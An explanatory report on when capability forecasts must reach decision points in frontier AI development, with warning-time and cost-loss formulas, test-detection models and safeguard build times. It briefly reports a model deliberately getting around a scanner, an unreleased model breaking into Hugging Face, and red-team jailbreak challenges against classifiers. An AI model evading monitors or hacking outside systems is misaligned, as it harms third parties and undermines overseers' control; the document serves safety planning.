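# When Capability Forecasts Would Have to Gate Frontier AI: Decision Points and the Warning Each One Needs

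## How a frontier model is made and where a forecast could stop it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the abilities that make these models useful, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting laboratory work, could also help someone break into critical computer systems or make a biological weapon. Safeguards against such uses take time to build, so developers and governments want warning of a dangerous ability before a model has it.

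A capability forecast is a dated, probabilistic statement about what a model that does not yet exist or is unfinished will be able to do. For example, a developer might forecast a 30% chance that the model it starts training in March will be able to break into well-defended networks on its own by December. To prevent harm, the forecast has to reach people at a gate, a decision point at which work may not proceed unless a stated condition holds, and it has to affect what happens there. A forecast is binding if, under a rule fixed beforehand, its result changes whether or how work passes the gate. It is only advice if executives read it and then do whatever they think best.

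### From the first contract to the last upgrade

Work on a new generation of models starts with contracts for chips, electricity and data centres. Senior executives sign these, often before the company has decided exactly what it will train. The danger at this point is financial, because no new model exists yet. A company that changes its mind can sublet the capacity or run its existing models on it.

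Researchers then train many small models to compare designs and data, and extrapolate from the results to the large run they are planning. Individual teams decide on these test runs and can drop one with little loss.

Pre-training is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of practice among its members, describes how research and assessment teams identify beforehand the runs that need more scrutiny because they might bring a jump in capability. The teams consider whether the company plans a major launch, how far the design and algorithms have improved, and how much computation the run will need. If they expect a large jump, they may recommend stronger safeguards, closer monitoring or a change to the training data, though it is mostly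 too late to change the data once the run is well under way. Stopping a run is otherwise fairly easy to reverse, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. But once a capable checkpoint exists, someone may steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can get that copy back.

In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. The tasks often involve running code or using other software, so at this stage the model can cause damage as well as describe it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranked frontier RL runs and internal use as the company's riskiest workloads, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A developer can pause an RL run, as OpenAI did for two weeks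 that summer, but cannot undo what the model has already done to someone else's computers.

Staff use, or internal deployment, is the use of an unreleased model inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, that can block internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. Managers can withdraw a model from staff, but any code it has already written for the company remains. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one new model after incidents that included the model deliberately getting around a scanner.

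Outside testers also examine the model, but their role is only advisory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described an arrangement for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. Testing takes less time than the other stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of a model near a danger level take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something worrying.

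A company's top leaders decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A developer can later restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. The Forum points out that quick withdrawal helps with risks that grow gradually but does little against sudden, severe harm. The developer can also hold a model back before release. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

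Better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) can improve a model's abilities after release. OpenAI therefore reassesses a model when an update brings an unexpectedly large improvement, or when the company opens the model to fine-tuning or releases its weights.

### Measuring one model and forecasting the next

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish evaluating existing models from forecasting future ones. Testers can interact with an existing model directly, but they can only infer a future model's abilities from the models they already have. A gate before release can therefore rest on measurements of the finished model, while a gate before training has to rest on a forecast. A developer that uses tests of its previous model to justify starting the next training run is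 forecasting, even if nobody writes down a probability.

Tests can prove that a model has an ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model may fail only because the testers did not know how to bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark of software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. OpenAI accepts that tests can miss abilities and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

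A forecast built on such tests has the same weakness and needs further assumptions. The usual method is to look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and to assume that training can safely continue until the precursor appears. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that the model gains the dangerous ability between scheduled tests, or that one improvement may produce both abilities together, leaving no warning period. Their argument is conceptual and shows that warnings can fail, but not how often. The Frontier Model Forum, writing for the developers, also concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how particular benchmark gains will translate into real-world capabilities, though it still finds sharp departures from the historical pattern informative.

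Developers make forecasts even when they do not call them that. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI had chosen the model's safeguards based on a mistaken expectation of its capabilities.

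One thing the forecaster does know in advance is roughly how big the planned run is. The common yardstick is effective compute: training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that runs of different years can be compared on one scale. The two factors multiply. A worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a year's progress consisting of three times the computation and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which gives

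3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute.

Progress at double that rate would mean 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18.

Developers have used effective compute to decide when to test. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would usually have applied first. Anthropic had added that rule because it had no good measure of how much those later improvements contributed, and any forecast that relies on effective compute alone also lacks one. Effective compute describes what goes into a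 model, and nobody has a fixed rate for converting it into a capability such as writing a working cyberattack.

### High and Critical capability

Most developers' safety policies commit them to strengthening safeguards or stopping if a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. In December 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine companies used capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

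OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. The company tracks three areas:

| Area | High: the model can | Due at High | Critical: the model can |
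|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | the same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale staff use | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
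| AI self-improvement | help each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | security controls | fully automate AI research |

The heaviest requirement for a High model usually applies at release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

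The difference comes from first exposure, the earliest date on which a model could cause the harm in question, whether in training, through theft, in staff use or after release. Amateurs who want help with a known poison generally have to wait until they can access the model. A model that can break out of its test environment could cause harm before any user has access to it, and a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights halfway through training.

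This greatly changes when the warning is needed. Suppose pre-training starts in January, RL in May and public release in October, and a safeguard takes six months to build. If the safeguard is due at release, work on it must begin in April. By then the developer has a partly trained model, and early tests on it may give useful signs. If the model could become Critical as soon as RL begins, the safeguard is due in May and work on it must begin the previous November, two months before pre-training starts, when there is no model to test. For any safeguard that takes this long, a Critical gate therefore depends on a forecast, whereas a High gate can often rely on measurement.

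OpenAI's policy lets forecasts trigger action in three cases. If forecasts suggest that a model may pose a severe risk during development, the company is to pick a checkpoint and assess it under the policy. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, work on safeguards starts before any formal finding. And a model that OpenAI forecasts to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, as if it had already reached that level. As written, the last clause comes close to making a forecast binding. But none of the three clauses states how probable the danger must be, how far ahead anyone must look, or who makes the forecast, so the people running the project can always decide that the condition has not yet been met. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber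 capabilities* (2026) cites recent tests of that model and expert assessments as the grounds, so the conclusion rested on measurement rather than a forecast.

Developers also change their promises. OpenAI has announced that it will revise its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. It replaced that policy in February 2026. The current policy still sets out capability thresholds and recommends industry-wide protections for each, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. A published threshold is therefore not a gate by itself, and anyone relying on one has to check what the developer has promised to do when a model reaches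 it.

### Stages that overlap

The steps from contract to upgrade never followed a perfectly neat order, and they now overlap more. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning models could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which allowed more frequent releases. Several RL runs may now build on one pre-trained model, and staff may be using one version while the next is still in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in late summer 2026 the company was preparing Astra for release while it kept a large RL run paused and then restarted it. Some of the delayed runs were for future versions of the same model.

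It is hard to attach a gate to "the model" because a developer that approves a pre-training run in January may have several models descended from it by autumn. These may have different abilities and dates of first exposure, and a forecast about the original run may fit none of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, which ties the check to the run rather than the product. A forecast for such a gate has to specify which checkpoint the run starts from, how much more training the model will get, and which tools it will have during that training.

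## How to calculate the warning a decision needs

Two lengths of time determine how early a forecast must arrive. Preparation time, P, is the time people need to decide on a safeguard, build it and test it. Reach, r, is the time from a decision to first exposure. Work on the safeguard has to start at least P months before first exposure, and the decision comes r months before first exposure. The warning needed before the decision, in months, is therefore

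W = max(0, P − r).

When P is shorter than r, W is zero, because the developer can make the decision first, start the safeguard later and still finish it in time.

The forecast must also reach max(P, r) months ahead. A forecaster who warns on the last day for starting the safeguard needs a forecast that reaches P months ahead. If the decision comes before that day, the forecast must cover the r months from the decision to first exposure, or the decision cannot depend on it.

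If the warning comes late, the developer must delay by the shortfall or go ahead without the safeguard. For example, a developer that needs eight months of warning and gets five would have to wait three months for the safeguard.

Emergency managers in the United States already do this subtraction. FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) describes a tool that combines the forecast arrival of dangerous winds with the time it takes to clear an area, so that managers know when to decide. If the winds will arrive at six on Saturday evening and clearing a town takes 36 hours, the evacuation order has to go out by six on Friday morning. Unlike a mayor facing a hurricane, a developer largely sets its own date of first exposure. A late forecast therefore delays the developer and costs it money, but becomes dangerous only if the developer refuses to wait.

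### An example schedule

Suppose a developer signs a contract for computing capacity in month 0 and releases the resulting model in month 26. By release, the developer needs a safeguard against public misuse that takes ten months to build. These figures are illustrative, and real preparation times vary widely.

| Decision | Month | Reach to release | Warning needed | Forecast must see ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
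| Sign the compute contract | 0 | 26 months | 0 months | 26 months |
| Start pre-training | 18 | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Start RL | 21 | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Allow staff use | 24 | 2 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| Release | 26 | 0 months | 10 months | 10 months |

The last four rows all give the same date, month 16, which is two months before pre-training, five before RL, eight before staff use and ten before release. It is the last month in which work on the safeguard can start without delaying anything. Pre-training has not begun by then, so there is no model to test.

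Signing the contract needs no warning, because month 16 is still far off. But if the developer wants to sign a smaller contract because of what the model might do at release, someone has to forecast 26 months ahead. An early decision thus needs less warning than a late one but a longer-range forecast. Usually the developer would do better to sign and keep collecting evidence until month 16, unless the contract commits it to something it cannot undo.

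Suppose the first sign of danger comes in month 20, from tests on the partly trained model. The safeguard is then ready in month 30, so release slips by four months. In the meantime, the developer can still finish training and let staff use the model, provided that this danger begins only at release.

Both P and r are estimates, and planning on the average is a mistake. If a safeguard is equally likely to take 10 or 14 months, a developer that allows 12 will be two months late half the time. Whoever sets a gate should use a preparation time that the engineers will probably not exceed, and the earliest date the next stage might start.

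Protecting the model's weights from theft gives a very different answer. Suppose the security work takes 30 months and must be finished when RL starts, in month 21. The developer then has to begin the work nine months before it signs the compute contract. It needs warning 9 months before the contract, 27 months before pre-training and 30 months before RL, and in every case the forecast has to cover the next 30 months. If the developer waits until it signs the contract to begin, it can't start RL until month 30, nine months late.

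### Theft, misaligned action and misuse

The two safeguards in the example have different deadlines because someone could steal capable weights as soon as they exist, while the public gets access only at release. Misaligned action, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, can begin between those points, once the model has tools during RL. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows much the same order. The company relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model, and protection against misuse and large-scale misalignment when outsiders start using it.

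*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, takes the stricter view that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. That is right if the threat is a state that can steal the weights, but too strict if it is an amateur with no access to them. The same ability can therefore have a different date of first exposure for each kind of person or system that might use it.

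The warning therefore has to be calculated separately for each hazard and its safeguard, and the safeguard that takes longest to build does not always have to be started first. Suppose monitoring for RL takes six months to build and has to be running in month 21. Work on it has to start in month 15, a month before work on the release safeguard, which takes ten months.

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 was the kind of delay the formula describes, because its safeguards were due when training reached a dangerous level and were not ready. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and widen its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

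### Faster preparation allows a better forecast

Shortening P lets the developer wait for a later forecast, which will usually be more accurate. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, measured this benefit for tropical storms, using US National Hurricane Center forecasts from the 2014 to 2018 seasons. Evacuation decisions typically come 48 to 72 hours ahead of the storm. In some regions, every six hours cut from that lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

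Long preparation leads to many false alarms even when forecasts are good. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used a model of storm motion built from historical tracks. It found that officials who will accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must also accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. If safeguards took years to build, a capability gate that seldom missed a dangerous model would likewise stop many harmless ones.

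Preparing faster lets a decision-maker wait for a later forecast, but the later forecast is not always better. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* found that the false alarm rate levels off at a lead time of about 40 hours, so cutting preparation from, say, 60 hours to 50 would hardly help. In New Orleans, the largest gain came from cutting it from 24 hours to 18. Regnier's later study found gains at longer lead times, perhaps because it used real forecasts rather than simulated storms. For AI, the benefit likewise depends on how far ahead capability forecasts have any skill. If they had none beyond a year, cutting the preparation time for weight security from 30 months to 24 would let the developer decide later, but not with a better forecast.

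### How probable the danger has to be

The warning formula gives the date by which someone must decide. It does not give the probability at which they should act. Weather forecasters have a standard rule for that, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, which means when

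p > C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects ratios of the cost of protecting against a danger to the loss that protection prevents, taken from real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With ratios this low, people in these trades should act on dangers that probably won't happen. The same is true of many hurricane evacuations. If 76% are false alarms, evacuating is still worthwhile on average if it costs less than 24% of the loss it prevents when the hurricane hits.

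If an AI model could cause a loss of $10 billion, a hold that costs $60 million is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds 0.6%, while a delay that costs $5 billion is worthwhile only when it exceeds 50%. A forecast of 5% would therefore justify the hold but not the delay. C has to include everything the developer gives up, such as the cost of idle chips and late revenue, minus whatever it earns by using the chips for something else.

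The p in the rule is the probability of the loss. To get it from a capability forecast, the probability that a model will have the capability must be multiplied by the probability that such a model would cause the loss. If there is a 30% chance that the model will be able to break into well-defended networks, and a 5% chance that such a model would cause the loss, then p is 1.5%. Using 30% as p would overstate the case for acting by a factor of twenty.

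Richardson also assumes reliable probabilities, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can correct a bias by looking at past forecasts. That is hard for a threshold of 0.6%, because it would take thousands of comparable forecasts to tell whether the true rate was 0.6% or 0.3%, and there have been far fewer frontier models than that.

A forecaster should still give a probability and leave the yes-or-no decision to the person who bears the consequences. In Richardson's data, a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead had no value for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, while the probability forecast was more useful to all users. A developer who hears only that a model "will probably not be Critical" cannot tell whether the remaining chance is 40% or 0.4%, which call for different decisions.

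### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Waiting for the next forecast is often an option too. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extended the cost-loss rule to cover it. Let C₂ be the cost of acting now and C₁ the cost of acting after the next forecast. Let p′ be the chance that the next forecast will call for action, and p̂ the chance that the harm happens anyway if it does not. Acting now is better when

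C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L.

Suppose starting a safeguard now costs $100 million, and starting it in three months costs $300 million because release would slip. There is a 30% chance that the next forecast will show that the safeguard is needed. If it doesn't, there is a 0.5% chance of the $10 billion loss. Waiting then costs 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 0.005 × 10,000 = $125 million on average, so the developer should start now. If a later start still cost $100 million, waiting would cost only $65 million on average.

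Acting early makes sense only if it is less burdensome than acting later. In the example schedule, waiting does little harm before month 16, but from then on each month of waiting delays release by a month. Month 16 is therefore the natural time to decide. Jewson and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts and found that it generally beat three simpler schemes, though not for every combination of costs. The method requires knowing how much forecasts tend to change from one to the next, which takes a record of repeated forecasts about the same thing.

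### When the safeguard only partly works

Few AI safeguards prevent the whole loss. Richardson's more general version of the rule divides the cost of acting by the loss that acting can prevent, so if a safeguard prevents a fraction e of the loss, the threshold becomes C/(eL). If the safeguard prevents half the loss, the threshold for the $60 million hold rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the $5 billion delay would not save more than it costs even if the harm were certain.

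The fraction of the loss that a hold prevents depends on what people do with the time. If the developer releases the model with the same safeguards after the hold, the loss is delayed and may not be reduced at all. Much the same happens if a rival releases an equally dangerous model during the hold. A developer that proposes a hold should therefore be able to name the safeguard it will finish before the hold ends.

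### When the loss is catastrophic or unknown

The $10 billion loss in the example is modest for this subject. It is equivalent to about a thousand deaths, since US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a loss of $300 billion, a delay costing $5 billion is worthwhile if the probability of that loss exceeds about 1.7%.

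*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same value of life to human extinction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk each year for ten years, or about 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. These numbers ignore future generations and rest on guesses about how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. Jones finds that it makes sense to spend little or nothing when the risk is low and spending would do little to reduce it.

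The cost-loss rule is little help at a gate when losses are that large. If everyone in the United States died, the loss at $10 million each would be about $3.4 quadrillion, and a $5 billion delay would be justified at a probability of about 1.5 in a million. No forecaster can tell 1.5 in a million from 15 in a million. The rule would justify almost any delay on almost any forecast, so the argument has to be about whether the delay would reduce the risk and what harm it would do. That harm may include deaths as well as lost money. Jones recalls his earlier result that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality.

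The threshold also depends on whose loss is counted. A developer pays for a delay itself but would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. If it expects to bear $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, its threshold for the $60 million hold is 6%, while society's is 0.6%. Any forecast between the two would lead the developer to go ahead when the public would want it to wait. Risk aversion lowers the threshold. Richardson notes that people who fear a single large loss will act at lower probabilities than the simple ratio suggests, and a government facing a catastrophe that can happen only once has good reason to be that cautious.

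When nobody can estimate the loss, a committee can still use the rule to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify acting. At a probability of 2%, the $60 million hold is worth its cost if the loss exceeds $3 billion, and the $5 billion delay is worth its cost if the loss exceeds $250 billion. A committee that cannot agree on the exact damage from a cyberattack on a power grid may still agree on whether it would exceed $3 billion.

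The probability may also be in dispute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises governments for trying to predict AI threats first and prepare second, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude on timelines and abilities can appear abruptly. It proposes identifying the means of response that would be needed across many plausible futures. This objection is strongest for safeguards that take a long time to build. If credible estimates of the probability run from 1% to 20%, the $60 million hold passes and the $5 billion delay fails at every estimate, so the developer need not settle the argument to decide on either. A better forecast matters only for a measure whose threshold falls inside that range, such as one costing $500 million.

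### How testing can give early warning, and how it fails

Tests on existing models are the main evidence for most of these forecasts. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how well a series of tests tracks a growing danger. It places every test on a single scale of danger. Tests above an AI model's true level never detect danger, while tests below that level may or may not. The testers estimate the AI model's level as the highest one at which a test detects danger.

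Suppose the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. Once AI models have moved a distance d past a threshold, the chance that the testers still haven't noticed is

e^(−kd).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and AI models advancing one unit per step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (k of about 2 and 0.5). The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. The less sensitive tests take 1.5 steps and never detect it in just under 10% of cases.

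The results get much worse if nobody has built tests for the higher levels. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time and the better ones about 10%. When the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Testing only for the most severe dangers is the opposite mistake. Testers may eventually detect the crossing, but they don't see the danger approaching, so the people who have to build safeguards get no notice.

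Competition can produce the first of these failures gradually. In one simulation, developers fund tests well at first, then cut back as the rewards of moving fast grow. The estimates are accurate until AI models outgrow the tests. The error then jumps just past the threshold, when people may have come to trust the results. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss a correct early warning as a false positive, which better tests will not prevent.

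The percentages are illustrative. The model puts all dangers on one scale and allows no false alarms, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out k for real evaluations. But the formula shows why the alarm should be set below the dangerous level. When a test detects that level, the danger has already arrived and the safeguard still takes P months to build.

The developer has to set the alarm at a precursor, early enough to cover both the preparation time and the time testers need to notice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the abilities a project must report and those that would make it pause. Suppose each step of progress takes four months and the developer wants a 90% chance of catching the precursor in time. With k at 0.5 throughout, testers need about 4.6 steps, or 18 months. With k at 2, they need a little over one step,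 or five months. Adding ten months to build the release safeguard gives a buffer of 28 months with the weaker tests and 15 with the better ones.

In the example schedule, with the weaker tests, AI models would have to reach the precursor two months before the compute contract. With the better tests, they would have to reach it by month 11. Pre-training starts in month 18, so in both cases the alarm has to come from tests on an earlier model.

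## How long safeguards take to build

The example schedule used invented preparation times of ten months for a release safeguard and thirty months for weight security. Real preparation times range from a few days for repairing a filter that blocks dangerous answers to several years for building a data centre that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Most of the usable dates come from Anthropic, and other developers may be faster or slower.

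Preparation can involve research, engineering, testing and approval. Research is the hardest to schedule, because nobody knows beforehand whether a method will work. Approval also takes time, which is easy to forget. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, includes an internal report on how long to keep customers' data. Staff finished the report on 29 March 2026, and the company took until 5 May to decide whether to set a new goal based on it.

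### Anthropic's protections against misuse

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. ASL-3 models needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic expected these requirements to matter within a year or two and was already preparing the measures.

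Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. That was 20 months after it published the policy, but that time includes waiting as well as work on the protections.

Anthropic first had to decide what to defend against. Biosecurity specialists helped it work out how people with basic scientific training might use a model to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), such people would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences on almost any question in a field.

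By October 2024, engineers were building four layers of defence, according to a plan on Anthropic's (2026) policy page. Staff would vet customers who needed looser restrictions. Classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would block requests and answers in real time. Slower classifiers would examine conversations afterwards, and a response team would fix any weaknesses discovered.

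Testing took several rounds. In an early study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. But the classifiers meant for Anthropic's products were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic tested those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

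That model came out in February 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided after the launch to have the protections ready for its next most advanced model. The company therefore took about three months to go from a firm decision to protections in use. It could move that quickly because engineers had been building the system since at least the previous autumn.

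The work lasted at least seven months, from October 2024 to May 2025, and at most a little over 20 if it began around the time of the policy. Outsiders can't tell how many people worked on it in the first year, or whether they worked on it continuously. A developer starting from nothing should allow a period between those two figures. One that copies Anthropic's published method may need less, because it can skip much of the research. Anthropic's result was also narrow, since the real-time classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

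Repairing a safeguard is much faster than building one. Anthropic can often stop a new jailbreak within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but it expects to need weeks or months if an attack exposes a fundamental weakness. An attacker who needs two months of help from a model would lose access partway through if the repair took ten days, but might finish before a longer repair was complete.

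### Protecting model weights from theft

ASL-3 also added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the model weights, and because the weights are so large, limits on outgoing data make them harder to copy unnoticed. By May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked in security or related jobs.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard became easier to meet while the company was working towards it. In 2023, the standard required that even a state could not steal the model weights without significant expense. By 2025, it no longer covered state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, in what it called a minor revision. The limits on outgoing data were still preliminary. A developer aiming for the original standard should expect to take longer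 than Anthropic did.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, based partly on interviews with about 30 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
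| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, most communication disabled in hardware, eight independent layers |

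From level 4, security begins to affect the building's design. RAND's experts no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so special hardware has to enforce the limits on outgoing data. The storage also has to resist eavesdropping, including simple attempts to read computers' electromagnetic emissions. Level 5 requires companies to rethink how they build data centres. A developer that wants these measures should specify them before construction starts, or it may have to rebuild.

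Estimates for the top two levels are vague. In 2024, RAND expected some of the work to take years and judged level 5 impossible at the time, partly because some necessary equipment did not exist. It thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed more about these levels than about the lower ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would do much to hinder the most capable states.

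Companies started well below security level 5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice as short of level 5 and calls for cooperation with data-centre providers and governments. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach that level. The specification is also new, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was in its first revision in May 2026.

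Estimates of how long a safeguard will take to build can change within months. In May 2026, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, its staff had built prototype isolated environments and were running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. Anthropic planned to run some models in such environments "in the near future". But staff had mostly set aside physical security, and the company was still far from working this way every day.

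Anthropic is also working on a broad programme of security improvements, which was under way by May 2026 and is due on 1 July 2027. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams, including those in AI, as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the capability will arrive up to six months before the company finishes the security work. Anthropic expects to have met most of its safety goals by early 2027, but to be sure of finishing the security work by then, it should have started six months earlier.

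### Building tests and running human trials

Developers need time to find out whether a safeguard is necessary. In September 2023, Anthropic was developing tests for biological weapons risk with outside experts. A year later, it reported that some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also could not use its methods to confidently predict how much further it could scale up a model before reaching a danger level. It lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

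In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but a high score does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Researchers have to observe novices attempting the work to find out whether they could.

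Researchers can do part of this testing on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. These tasks don't measure whether someone can handle cells and equipment.

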